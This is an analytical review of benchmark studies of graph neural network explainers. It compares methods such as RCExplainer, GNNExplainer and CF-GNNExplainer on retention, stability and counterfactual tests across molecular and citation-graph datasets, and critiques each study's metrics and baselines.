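The factual tests use the retention score in label form. No method came first on every dataset. RCExplainer did exceptionally well on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, but poorly on the film collaboration dataset IMDB-B and the sentence dataset Graph-SST2. GNNExplainer's results also varied widely across datasets. PGExplainer did worse than the other methods on most datasets.

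Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer and GNNExplainer because the two had the highest retention on average. Their conference slides make the stronger claim that these two outperform all other explainers, but the paper supports only the claim about averages. An average over very different datasets is a reasonable basis for a default choice, but RCExplainer was not the best method for sentences or film networks.

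The averages also cover only methods that search by altering the graph, which leaves out gradient methods, though these had done well on realistic graphs in *GraphFramEx*. The study does not include a random choice of edges for comparison, which would show how much of a score comes from the model predicting the same class on almost any fragment.

Retention sometimes fell when an explanation gained edges. This can happen in any method that ranks edges individually, because the value of an edge depends on which others are already in the explanation. For paper P, adding link *c* to an explanation that contains only *a* lowers the probability of class A, and then adding *d* lowers it further.

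### Agreement between runs

The two recommended methods differ most in stability. Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer three times with different random seeds, kept the top ten edges each time, and measured the Jaccard similarity between each pair of runs. The table gives the range over the three pairs. The last column gives the estimated similarity between two random selections of ten edges in a graph of average size.

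| Dataset | Average edges per graph | RCExplainer | GNNExplainer | Random selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 73 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.28 | about 0.1 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.18–0.19 | about 0.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.47 | about 0.2 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.44 | about 0.2 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.3 |
| AIDS | 16 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.80 | about 0.5 |

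RCExplainer is far more consistent than GNNExplainer on all six datasets. Other methods sometimes score higher than RCExplainer, with CF² reaching 0.77 on Mutagenicity and TAGExplainer 0.74 to 0.78. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, which fits its low scores. For ten-edge explanations, a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 means that two runs share about three edges.

Graph size explains much of the variation down each column. An average AIDS molecule has fewer than 20 edges, so two selections of ten must overlap, and in a graph with ten edges or fewer they are identical. GNNExplainer's 0.80 on AIDS is therefore not good evidence that it is stable there. Small graphs also raise the average overlap expected by chance, so the true chance level for a whole dataset is probably higher than the table's estimate for an average graph.

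The experiment with other architectures suggests how high that level might be. The team compared explanations of the GCN with explanations of three other models: a graph attention network (GAT), a graph isomorphism network (GIN) and GraphSAGE. GNNExplainer and CF² both scored 0.28 for all three on Proteins and 0.80 for all three on AIDS. Two unrelated methods are unlikely to get the same scores unless something other than the models determines them, and chance overlap is the obvious candidate. GNNExplainer's agreement between seeds on these two datasets is also 0.28 and 0.80. Its repeated explanations of one model may therefore agree no more than random selections would, although the benchmark has no random baseline to confirm this.

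Kosan and colleagues attribute RCExplainer's stability to its search for edges whose removal strongly affects the prediction. That can't be the reason here, because setting λ to 1 removed this part of the method. The network that RCExplainer trains on many graphs at once is a more likely cause. PGExplainer also has such a network, and its runs agree with each other more than GNNExplainer's do on five of the six datasets, all except MUTAG.

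### Noise and other architectures

Explanations from RCExplainer and PGExplainer changed least when the team added or deleted a few edges at random. When the team added noise to the node features in Mutagenicity and Proteins, GNNExplainer was the least stable of four methods. Edge changes chosen by an adversarial attack altered the explanations more than random changes did, and again affected GNNExplainer most.

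Noise can change an explanation without lowering its retention score. On Proteins and IMDB-B, some methods kept roughly the same retention as noise increased, even though they selected different edges. Retention and stability therefore have to be measured separately.

Changing the architecture produced the lowest agreement. RCExplainer's similarity between the GCN and the other models was 0.26 to 0.33 on IMDB-B and 0.37 to 0.42 on Proteins, less than half its similarity between seeds. PGExplainer was more consistent across architectures on Mutagenicity and IMDB-B. Kosan and colleagues treat this low agreement as a stability problem, but it may not be a fault, because two networks can predict the same class using different edges, and an explainer that is faithful to both should then give different explanations. If an explainer returned the same edges for every architecture, those edges might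 reflect the data rather than the model.

### Changing the prediction

For the counterfactual tests, the table lists the share of graphs whose class stayed the same, followed by the average number of edited edges, and lower is better for both.

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.40 / 1.1 | 0.90 / 1.0 | 0.55 / 17 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.40 / 1.0 | 0.50 / 2.8 | out of memory |
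| IMDB-B | 0.72 / 1.0 | 0.81 / 8.6 | 0.96 / 219 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 0.90 / 1.0 | 0.96 / 10.5 | out of memory |
| AIDS | 0.91 / 1.0 | 0.98 / 5.3 | 0.84 / 165 |
| Proteins | 0.96 / 1.0 | 1.00 / – | out of memory |

RCExplainer has the lowest share on five of the six datasets. CLEAR does better on AIDS, but it makes 165 edits to molecules that have 16 bonds on average, so its output hardly resembles the original graph.

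RCExplainer is the best of the three methods, but it still fails to change the class for 40 percent of the Mutagenicity graphs, 91 percent of the AIDS graphs and 96 percent of the Proteins graphs. Some of these graphs may have no small deletion that changes the class, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish them from graphs where RCExplainer missed one.

RCExplainer's average explanation size is close to 1, so nearly all its successes consist of deleting one edge. A simple search can find every such edge by deleting the graph's edges one at a time and running the model after each deletion, which takes about 31 runs for an average Mutagenicity graph. This search would succeed on every graph where RCExplainer succeeds with one edge, and perhaps on more. RCExplainer would still be faster on large graphs, but without this search as a baseline, the table can't show whether RCExplainer's training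 finds anything the search would miss.

The ranking on MUTAG is also uncertain. Its test set has only about 19 graphs, so a single graph changes the share of unchanged predictions by about 5 points. With three seeds, that share was 40, 60 and 55 percent for RCExplainer and 55, 55 and 65 percent for CLEAR. RCExplainer is ahead with the first and third seeds and behind with the second. The main table uses the first seed.

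How often RCExplainer fails depends heavily on the model it explains. The next table gives the share of unchanged predictions for each architecture.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| IMDB-B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| AIDS | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
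| Proteins | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

On AIDS, the share of predictions left unchanged falls from 91 percent for the GCN to 10 percent for the GAT, although both models classify more than 99 percent of the test molecules correctly. The GAT's predictions are evidently much easier to overturn by deleting a bond. The ranking of the explainers can change too. On IMDB-B, CLEAR leaves fewer predictions unchanged than RCExplainer for all three alternative architectures, though it makes hundreds of edits. A deletion score therefore depends partly on the model being explained, and a comparison on one architecture could easily favour a different explainer than a comparison on another.

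RCExplainer's counterfactual explanations have similarities between seeds of 0.84 to 1.00, but these scores can be high even when runs disagree, because Kosan and colleagues compare the edited graphs, which contain nearly all the original edges. For example, if two runs each delete a different bond from a molecule with 31 bonds, the edited graphs share 29 of the 31, a similarity of 0.94, although the runs disagree completely about which bond matters. The reported similarity on Mutagenicity is not much higher, at 0.96 to 0.98. The comparison also covers only graphs for which both runs found a counterfactual, a small minority of the graphs in Proteins.

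GNNX-Bench also tested feature noise by altering the features of some nodes. On MUTAG, RCExplainer found no counterfactual explanation for any test graph with 10, 30, 40 or 50 percent of nodes altered, while CLEAR's success rate did not change. On the much larger Mutagenicity dataset, the share of graphs whose prediction RCExplainer failed to change rose only from 0.40 to about 0.50, so the MUTAG result may be partly due to the small number of test graphs.

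### Retraining without the explanation

The team also deleted the factual explanations and ran the model on the rest of each graph. Deleting up to ten edges changed few predictions on Proteins and IMDB-B, where graphs are large, but changed more on the datasets with smaller graphs. The tested explainers were not trained for this task, since the factual versions of RCExplainer and CF² omit the counterfactual term.

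Next, the researchers trained a new GNN on the graphs with their explanations removed. Its accuracy stayed close to the original GNN's, even when they removed the ten highest-ranked edges from each graph. They also trained a new GNN on the explanations alone. Its accuracy generally rose as the explanations included more edges, but it often stayed below the original GNN's.

In the main text, Kosan and colleagues conclude from this that the explainers explain the model well but don't capture all the signals in the data. In the appendix, they write that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. Only the conclusion about the data follows from the experiment, because a retrained network is a different model and can learn from evidence that the original never used. Suppose papers like P also contain words that reveal their class, but the original model relies only on links.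 Deleting *a* and *b* would remove the entire reason for its prediction, but a new model trained on what remains could still classify the papers by their words.

### Molecules that fall apart

A counterfactual explanation can also serve as recourse, meaning a change someone could make to get a different outcome. A chemist might want to know how to alter a mutagenic molecule to make it harmless. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023) gives formaldehyde as an example. Removing one edge and adding one node and two edges turns it into formic acid, which the model classifies as non-mutagenic. RCExplainer could not propose this change because it only deletes edges.

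Kosan and colleagues tested whether edited molecules are realistic by counting how many were still connected (in one piece). On Mutagenicity, about 233 of RCExplainer's edited graphs would have been connected if the rate had matched the test set's, but only 70 were. On AIDS, the expected number was 17.6 and the actual number was 8. There was no significant difference on MUTAG or Proteins. CF² did worse, with no connected graphs on Mutagenicity or AIDS.

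This result is almost unavoidable for a method that deletes one bond, because a molecule stays in one piece only if the deleted bond belongs to a ring. Connectedness is also only a rough check, since a connected graph can still give an atom an impossible number of bonds. In their slides, Kosan and colleagues conclude that the predicted counterfactuals are very probably not valid molecules, but a count of connected graphs can't establish that. The failure matters mainly for recourse, because a deletion that splits a molecule can still correctly identify the bond on which the prediction depends.

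An explanation can score better but be less useful, as one example from MUTAG shows. In a mutagenic molecule with an NO₂ group attached to a benzene ring, RCExplainer changed the prediction by deleting one edge, while CF² deleted three, which removed the whole NO₂ group. RCExplainer's explanation scores better because it is smaller, but Kosan and colleagues report that several chemists clearly preferred CF²'s. They don't say how many chemists they asked or how they asked them, and they describe this preference for only one molecule. In a second molecule, CF²'s explanation broke the rules of chemical bonding.

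The chemists judged plausibility, not faithfulness to the model. If deleting one edge changes the predicted class, RCExplainer's explanation is correct as a minimal counterfactual. Its factual explanation of the same molecule was also compact and scored well, but the team judged it meaningless to an expert.

### The advice for node classifiers

The final advice in Kosan and colleagues' appendix distinguishes several situations:

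| Purpose | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations, graph classification | RCExplainer |
| Counterfactual explanations, node classification | CF-GNNExplainer |
| Factual explanations of many new cases, graphs or nodes | RCExplainer |
| Factual explanations of single cases, graphs or nodes | GNNExplainer |
| High-stakes applications | RCExplainer |
| Tasks other than node and graph classification | TAGExplainer |

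The factual recommendations in GNNX-Bench cover nodes, but every factual test in the benchmark used graph classification. Anyone who follows the advice to use GNNExplainer or RCExplainer to explain the class of a paper in CiteSeer is therefore extrapolating from results on molecules, proteins, social networks and sentences. The advice may still be right, but a node's computation graph in a citation network differs from a molecule in several ways, including having thousands of word features.

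GNNX-Bench tests node classification only with counterfactual explainers, comparing CF-GNNExplainer with CF² on three artificial graphs. Each table cell gives the share of nodes whose class stayed the same, the average number of deleted edges, and the percentage of those edges that lie in a motif.

| Graph | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.50 / 1.03 / 100% | 0.76 / 4.55 / 75% |
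| Tree-Grid | 0.09 / 1.42 / 93% | 0.99 / 7.00 / 14% |
| BA-Shapes | 0.37 / 1.37 / 92% | 0.25 / 4.24 / 69% |

Kosan and colleagues write that CF-GNNExplainer consistently outperforms CF², and it does so in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is BA-Shapes, where CF² changes more predictions. CF²'s score there has an error margin of ±0.88, which is implausible for a share between 0 and 1 and probably a misprint. The overall result contradicts the 2022 paper by Tan and colleagues, who found CF² better. Kosan and colleagues note the conflict but do not resolve it.

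CF-GNNExplainer's results on Tree-Cycles also differ from those that Lucic and colleagues had published. The share of unchanged predictions is 0.50, whereas they had found 0.21. On Tree-Grid and BA-Shapes the shares are almost the same as theirs. The GNN's accuracy on Tree-Cycles is only 0.91, about what a model could reach by counting each node's links. A single deletion could also change such a model's prediction, because a cycle node that loses one of its two links looks like a leaf of the tree. CF-GNNExplainer's perfect accuracy on Tree-Cycles therefore doesn't show that the GNN had learned to recognise cycles.

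Kosan and colleagues left RCExplainer out of the node tests, and they are inconsistent about whether it can explain node classification. They list it as suitable for both graphs and nodes in their overview of counterfactual methods, but write in the caption to the node results that only CF-GNNExplainer and CF² can explain node classification. The caption is wrong about the method, because Bajaj and colleagues had already described and tested a version for nodes, although the public code may have supported only whole graphs.

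The evidence for RCExplainer on node classification therefore still came from its own designers. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks RCExplainer first on its leaderboard *Node Classification Explanation on BA-SHAPES synthetic (test)*. But all five entries date from July 2021 and match the table in Bajaj and colleagues' paper, so the leaderboard adds no independent evidence.

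Kosan and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer as the best transductive method, but the only other transductive methods in the factual tests were CF² and SubgraphX, which ran on fewer graphs. The case for GNNExplainer is therefore narrower than its place in the table suggests. They recommend RCExplainer for high-stakes use because it is consistent between runs and resistant to noise. These properties are useful, but the factual tests had no known correct explanations to compare with RCExplainer's.

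### A later benchmark

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, cite GNNX-Bench as earlier work on stability and sensitivity to architecture. They compared eight explainers on ten tasks, with about two million explanations, in new experiments rather than repeating those of GNNX-Bench. The tasks include regression and the classification of nodes, edges and graphs. They found that no explainer is best at everything, which agrees with the factual results of 2023.

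Their picture of stability is more favourable. They report that explainers are generally stable, whereas Kosan and colleagues found large differences between runs for most factual methods. The two studies measure different things. Instead of comparing the top ten edges, Nerini and colleagues compare all edge weights, after scaling each list of weights $s$ to length 1:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert_2}{2}$$

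This formula gives fairly high scores even to unrelated explanations. If two runs assigned every edge a random weight between 0 and 1, their stability would be about 0.65 in a large graph. By contrast, two random selections of ten edges from an average Proteins graph would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.1. A stability of 0.65 in the 2026 study and one of 0.28 in GNNX-Bench could therefore come from equally unstable explainers.

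The newer study does compare faithfulness with chance. To calculate a "pertinence" score, Nerini and colleagues delete edges in the order that the explainer ranks them, then in random orders, and count how often the explainer's order lowers the model's output faster. They found pertinence "severely lacking" in several widely used methods, even though those methods' explanations were generally stable.

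## Scores on the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed (2020 to 2026)

Most real-data tests of node explainers use at least one of the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) gives the sizes below. The last column is the accuracy Kipf and Welling reported when they introduced the GCN, training it on only 20 labelled papers per class.

| Graph | Papers | Links | Average links per paper | Word features | Classes | GCN accuracy |
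|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | 1,433 | 7 | 81.5% |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 4,732 | 2.9 | 3,703 | 6 | 70.3% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | 500 | 3 | 79.0% |

The features in Cora and CiteSeer record only whether each word occurs in a paper. PubMed, a graph of papers about diabetes, gives each word a TF-IDF weight, which is high when the word is frequent in a paper and rare in the others.

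Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed became common benchmarks for explainers because researchers already used them to test GNNs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an experimental survey, uses them because they are popular standard benchmarks and more realistic than artificial graphs. Unlike artificial graphs with planted explanations, however, they have no known correct answers against which to check an explainer's output.

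### A missing comparison

Bajaj and colleagues tested the node version of RCExplainer on artificial graphs but not on citation graphs. Later papers that use citation graphs often cite RCExplainer without running it. Two examples are *SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), which both run GNNExplainer. The nine explainers in *BAGEL* include GNNExplainer but not RCExplainer. Giorgi and colleagues describe RCExplainer but run neither method.

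Ranking the two on Cora, CiteSeer or PubMed therefore depends mostly on indirect evidence. GNNExplainer has been compared with other methods. The nearest substitute for RCExplainer is CF-GNNExplainer, which also deletes links to change a node's class, but it is a poor one because RCExplainer's node version puts most of its weight on keeping the prediction and uses one network for all nodes. CF-GNNExplainer's results can still show how often deleting links changes a paper's class.

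### When a paper's own text decides

On a citation graph, a GNN classifies a paper using the paper's own words and those of its neighbours. Suppose paper P's own text contributes +5 to class A, and its links *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* contribute +3, +3, −1 and −1 as before. The sum is 9. Keeping only *c* and *d* gives the lowest possible sum, 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, which is still class A. Deleting links therefore never changes the prediction, whichever of the 16 subsets remains.

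| Links in the explanation | Retention (label) | Retention drop | Deletion (label) | Deletion drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.000 |
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.047 |
| *c*, *d* | 1 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.000 |
| all four | 1 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.007 |

The label scores are the same in every row. An explainer that picks the two opposing links, or returns nothing, gets the same perfect retention as one that picks the two supporting links. The probability scores still differ between good and bad choices, but by less than 0.05. In the original example, where P's text contributed nothing, deleting *a* and *b* lowered the probability by 0.863.

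CF-GNNExplainer and RCExplainer can only delete links, so neither can change this paper's class. The full graph is at 9, and what remains after the best possible deletion is at 3, so RCExplainer's counterfactual loss $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is σ(9 × 3) = σ(27), which differs from 1 by about two parts in a trillion. The slope there is practically zero, so RCExplainer can learn almost nothing from this loss. The links it returns for P would therefore depend mainly on what its network learned from other papers.

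GNNExplainer would return link *a* because, with its size penalty of 0.005, keeping the link gives a slightly lower loss (0.0053) than keeping nothing (0.0067). A user who looks only at the edge mask would see link *a* as the explanation, although the text alone gives class A a probability of 0.993. The feature mask could show the text's role, but many comparisons score only edges or nodes.

### How many papers are like this?

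Baghershahi and colleagues introduced GSPELL, which translates a GNN's node embeddings into input for a large language model and prompts that model to identify the neighbouring papers that support the classification. Their version of Cora uses features from a text encoder. As a baseline, they gave the GCN only the paper to be classified, without its neighbours, and its prediction stayed the same in 77.5 percent of cases.

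Only 22.5 percent of the predictions needed any neighbours, so an explainer that returns no links already scores 77.5 percent. The last column below shows how much of the remaining gap to 100 percent each method closes, calculated as (kept − 77.5)/22.5. This is a net figure because a badly chosen subgraph can also lose predictions that the paper alone would keep.

| What the GCN receives | Predictions kept | Average nodes | Share of the gap closed |
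|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 77.5% | 1.0 | 0% |
| PGExplainer's selection | 82.0% | 9.0 | 20% |
| GSPELL's selection | 86.5% | 2.1 | 40% |
| A random half of the neighbourhood | 93.7% | 18.7 | 72% |
| A plain language model's selection | 94.5% | 3.3 | 76% |
| GNNExplainer's selection | 96.5% | 17.9 | 84% |

GNNExplainer has the highest retention, at 96.5 percent, but random selection comes within three points of it at almost the same size. Cora is homophilic, meaning that linked papers usually belong to the same class, so almost any large sample of neighbours indicates the right class. Compared with the two baselines, GNNExplainer's score is evidence of only a small advantage over chance, though it would look strong on its own.

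The plain language model keeps more predictions than GSPELL does, with about one extra node. Baghershahi and colleagues argue correctly that a language model can't explain a GNN without access to the GNN's internals, because someone could replace the GNN with any other function that makes the same predictions. But the language model can probably keep predictions by choosing neighbours on the same topic, which is enough on a homophilic graph. Retention on Cora therefore can't distinguish an explainer that has found what the GNN used from one that is good at recognising related papers.

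They criticise GNNExplainer for selecting nearly entire neighbourhoods. This fits their results on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, where it returns 1,931 nodes and the random half has 995, but on Cora it returns about half of the neighbourhood. The size also depends partly on settings, since GNNExplainer only ranks edges and someone has to choose a cut-off. Keeping only the two or three highest-ranked neighbours would have given a much more informative comparison with GSPELL.

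For the deletion test, the team removed each explanation and measured how much the GCN's accuracy fell, then did the same with a random set of equal size.

| Method on Cora | Fall after deleting the explanation | Fall after deleting random nodes | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.8 points | 7.8 points | 8.0 points | 2.0 |
| GSPELL | 5.8 points | 1.2 points | 4.6 points | 4.8 |

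They emphasise the ratio, which favours GSPELL, but the difference favours GNNExplainer. The ratio is sensitive to small changes in its denominator, which is only 1.2 points for GSPELL. If random deletion had caused a drop of 2.4 points instead, the ratio would have halved. Neither column shows which method is better, because one method deletes 18 nodes and the other deletes two. Both methods clearly beat random deletion, which is better evidence for GNNExplainer than its retention score.

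Experts also rated explanations from both methods on ten classification tasks. Such ratings measure plausibility. On Cora, GSPELL scored higher on seven of eight qualities, including trustworthiness (3.1 against 2.7), and lower on insightfulness (3.1 against 3.3). The differences were at most 0.5 points, with standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.6, and ten tasks are too few to show a reliable difference.

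### The opposite result

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, GNNExplainer ranked last on both measures for Cora. Their method, SliceGX, explains what a GNN has computed up to a chosen layer. For this comparison, they chose the final layer of a three-layer GCN and explained its output for 100 papers.

| Explainer | Deletion drop (high is good) | Retention drop (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| SliceGX | 0.712 | 0.053 |
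| FlowX | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| SubgraphX | 0.475 | 0.100 |
| SAME | 0.398 | 0.252 |
| PGExplainer | 0.274 | 0.204 |
| GraphMask | 0.126 | 0.720 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.109 | 0.817 |

A retention drop of 0.817 is very poor. Since the original probability can't exceed 1, the predicted class has an average probability of at most 0.183 when the model is given only GNNExplainer's selection. Random guessing among seven classes would give 0.143. In the GSPELL experiment, by contrast, the GCN predicted the same class for more than three quarters of the papers when it was given none of their neighbours.

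The explanations were also large enough, since Yu and colleagues set their size to 5 percent of all nodes in the graph, which is 135 papers in Cora. The average neighbourhood in the GSPELL experiment had about 37 nodes. Three-layer neighbourhoods can be larger, but 135 nodes would still cover most or all of many of them. An explanation that contains the whole computation graph has a retention drop of zero.

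In the deletion test, removing GNNExplainer's selection lowered the model's score by only 0.109, so the model, oddly, did far better on what GNNExplainer left out than on what it selected. GNNExplainer may have failed on that GCN, or the result may come from how the experiment turned edge weights into a subgraph, for instance if that step cut the explained paper off from its own features. The comparison has no node-only baseline, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

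GNNExplainer also does poorly on some datasets other than Cora. In the same experiments, it has the worst retention drop of all seven methods on BA-Shapes (0.726) and Tree-Cycles (0.661). It does much better on Coauthor CS, a larger graph of computer scientists who have written papers together, where its deletion drop is 0.430 and its retention drop is 0.153. Those scores place it at about the middle of the seven methods, with a retention drop close to those of SubgraphX and FlowX.

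SliceGX's lead also has causes other than better selection. SliceGX runs the model to check that its subgraph either keeps the prediction or changes it when removed, and returns the full neighbourhood if no subgraph passes. The 135-node limit applies only to what the team calls explanatory nodes, and SliceGX adds further nodes to connect them. The researchers also chose the 5 percent limit because fidelity was best there, and adjusted two of SliceGX's thresholds on Cora. The table therefore compares a tuned method that has a built-in check with methods that lack one.

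### Why the two Cora results can't be averaged

The same explainer on the same dataset kept 96.5 percent of predictions in one study and left the model almost guessing in another. The studies differ in nearly everything except the names:

| | Baghershahi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation size | 17.9 nodes on average | limit of 5% of the graph, or 135 nodes |
| Retention | share of labels kept | average drop in probability |
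| Deletion | fall in accuracy, judged by the true class | average drop in probability of the predicted class |
| Random baseline | yes | no |
| Node-only baseline | yes | no |
| GNNExplainer's retention | 96.5% (high is good) | 0.817 (low is good) |
| GNNExplainer's deletion | 15.8 points | 0.109 |

The deletion results are fairly close, at 15.8 points and 0.109, although the units differ. The retention results contradict each other. Switching from labels to probabilities could explain a moderate gap, since a model can keep predicting the same class while losing confidence, but it is unlikely to explain one this large. Different GCNs or different implementations of GNNExplainer are more likely causes.

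*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* averages its scores over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.95. Its GCNs have two layers, but it also explains a deeper architecture, GCNII, with 64 layers on Cora, 32 on CiteSeer and 16 on PubMed. With 64 layers, a paper's computation graph can include every paper connected to it, even indirectly. An explanation with a sparsity of 0.95 would then contain over a hundred papers, while in a neighbourhood of 37 it would contain about two. At the same sparsity, an explanation may be short enough to read for one model but too long for another.

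The survey also proposes a sensible alternative, "explanation confidence", which fixes how confident the model must remain in its prediction and then measures how sparse an explanation can be at that level. This would prevent GNNExplainer from getting the best score just by keeping 18 nodes, but it would not solve the problem of P's text, because an empty explanation would meet the confidence requirement and be as sparse as possible.

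*Distill n' Explain* (2023), which explains a GNN by training a simpler model to imitate it, also includes all three citation graphs. It selects nodes instead of edges and measures how much performance drops when only the selected nodes remain. The drop can be negative, meaning that the explanation alone gives better predictions than the full graph. This could happen when a paper in the graph has neighbours mostly from another field, because removing them takes away misleading evidence.

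### Random words and decoy links

Citation graphs have no known correct explanations, so some researchers have added random features to test explainers. The 2020 paper that introduced the explainer GraphLIME added ten to every node in Cora and PubMed and counted how often each explainer listed them as important. GNNExplainer selected them more often than GraphLIME did. This is a reason for caution about GNNExplainer's feature mask, but the test assumes that the model ignores the random features. A GNN trained on few labelled nodes may have learned to use some of them, and a faithful explainer should then report them.

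*BAGEL* contains a similar test for links. Its authors choose papers that the model misclassifies and link each one to training papers of its true class. They call these links decoys. They then retrain the model and look at the papers that it now classifies correctly. If an explanation contains $N_e$ links, $N_{de}$ of which are decoys, and there are $N_d$ decoys in total, the scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_{de}}{N_e}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{N_{de}}{N_d}$$

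This is better than planting a motif, because the change of class is evidence that the model uses the decoys. The evidence is not conclusive, since retraining changes the whole model and a few papers might have switched class without any new links. A control group of misclassified papers that receive no decoys would show how many switch anyway. The test is also unusually well suited to comparing GNNExplainer with RCExplainer, because it selects papers for which links probably matter.

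For explanations that include features, *BAGEL* measures retention in a way that takes a paper's own text into account. It adopts this score, RDT-fidelity, from *Zorro*. Everything outside the explanation stays in the graph but receives random feature values drawn from the dataset:

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\Phi(X \odot M + Z \odot (1-M)) = \Phi(X)\}\big]$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the features in the explanation and 0 for the others, and $Z$ contains the random values. Suppose the text of half of all papers contributes +5 to class A and the text of the other half contributes −5. If an explanation of P contains its four neighbours but not P's own words, the sum is 4 + 5 = 9 in half of the draws and 4 − 5 = −1 in the other half. Leaving out the text therefore lowers the score to 0.5, whereas ordinary retention would give the explanation a perfect score.

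To include GNNExplainer in node-based scores, *BAGEL* divides each edge's weight equally between the two nodes it joins. In a one-layer model, P is at one end of every relevant link, so it receives half of the total weight and always ranks first. This ranking would suggest that P's own text matters, although GNNExplainer's edge mask never tested this.

### Deleting links to change a paper's class

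Giorgi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that counterfactual explanations are hard to find on citation graphs by deleting links. Their method, COMBINEX, can delete links and change word features in the same search, and one variant changes only features. The table gives the percentage of predictions that each method changed. GraphConv is another GNN architecture.

| Graph and model | CF-GNNExplainer | Random link changes | COMBINEX, features only | Random feature changes |
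|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 16.5 | 24.0 | 100 | 12.7 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 10.8 | 12.3 | 100 | 51.4 |
| PubMed, GCN | 12.3 | 29.3 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Cora, GraphConv | 13.7 | 21.0 | 99.7 | 16.0 |
| CiteSeer, GraphConv | 7.1 | 7.6 | 100 | 48.1 |
| PubMed, GraphConv | 4.7 | 9.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

CF-GNNExplainer always changes fewer than 17 percent of predictions on these citation graphs, compared with 61 to 93 percent on the artificial graphs that Lucic and colleagues used. If many papers are like P, much of this failure must be unavoidable.

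Some of these failures are avoidable, however. Random changes succeed more often than CF-GNNExplainer in every row, so CF-GNNExplainer finds no answer for some papers whose class does depend on links. On Cora with the GCN, these make up at least 7.5 percent of the papers. Random changes are useless as explanations because they alter about 47 percent of the links, against less than 1 percent for CF-GNNExplainer, but they show when a change of class is possible. The GSPELL experiment offers another check, as 22.5 percent of its predictions changed when the GCN lost all neighbours. Deleting every link would therefore have changed at least that many.

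The perfect scores for feature changes don't prove that a paper's own words decide its class. COMBINEX can add words as well as remove them, and it can also change the words of neighbouring papers. Adding enough vocabulary from another field will make the model assign almost any paper to that field, even one it had classified entirely by its links. CF-GNNExplainer can only delete links. A fairer test of text against links would remove words without adding any, or allow new links as well as deletions.

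The same study contains an accidental experiment with a model that ignores links completely. Its third architecture is a Chebyshev network, whose layers compute

$$H = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} T_k(\tilde{L})\, X\, \Theta_k$$

where $\tilde{L}$ is a matrix derived from the graph, $X$ contains the features and $\Theta_k$ the learned weights. The researchers set $K$ to 1. Only the term for $k = 0$ remains, and $T_0$ is the identity matrix, so the layer reduces to $X\Theta_0$ and the graph drops out of the formula. They describe this case as similar to a GCN, but by their own formula it classifies each paper by its words alone.

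On PubMed and CiteSeer, CF-GNNExplainer and random link changes both altered exactly 0 percent of this model's predictions, as expected for a model that doesn't use links. The zeros therefore don't show a weakness in CF-GNNExplainer. CF², another method in the comparison, changed 9 percent of predictions on PubMed and 21 percent on CiteSeer. Deleting links can't have caused those changes, so CF²'s implementation must have altered something else.

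*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* reports that CF-GNNExplainer has "exceptionally high validity on most datasets" for node classification, where validity is the share of predictions changed. Two of its four node datasets are Cora and PubMed, so "most" must include at least one of them. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 to 16 percent for the GCNs in COMBINEX.

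Tuning may be part of the explanation. Giorgi and colleagues tuned COMBINEX extensively but ran the baselines with the settings from their original papers. Lucic and colleagues had chosen CF-GNNExplainer's settings for artificial graphs, where the links carry nearly all the information. Differences between the trained models may matter just as much, because deleting links changes a GNN's predictions more easily when it relies more on neighbours. The same uncertainty would apply to RCExplainer, whose published settings for nodes also come from artificial graphs.

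### Time, memory and repeated runs

PubMed often causes practical problems. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, could not run GNNExplainer on it with a 16 GB graphics card. *Distill n' Explain* left PGM-Explainer out of its PubMed comparison because the method took up to an hour to explain a single prediction. A ranking on PubMed may therefore cover fewer methods than one on Cora, and a missing score may reflect the hardware or the code more than the method. GNNExplainer, for example, needs only the computation graph of the paper whose classification it is explaining, which in a two-layer model is usually a tiny part of PubMed.

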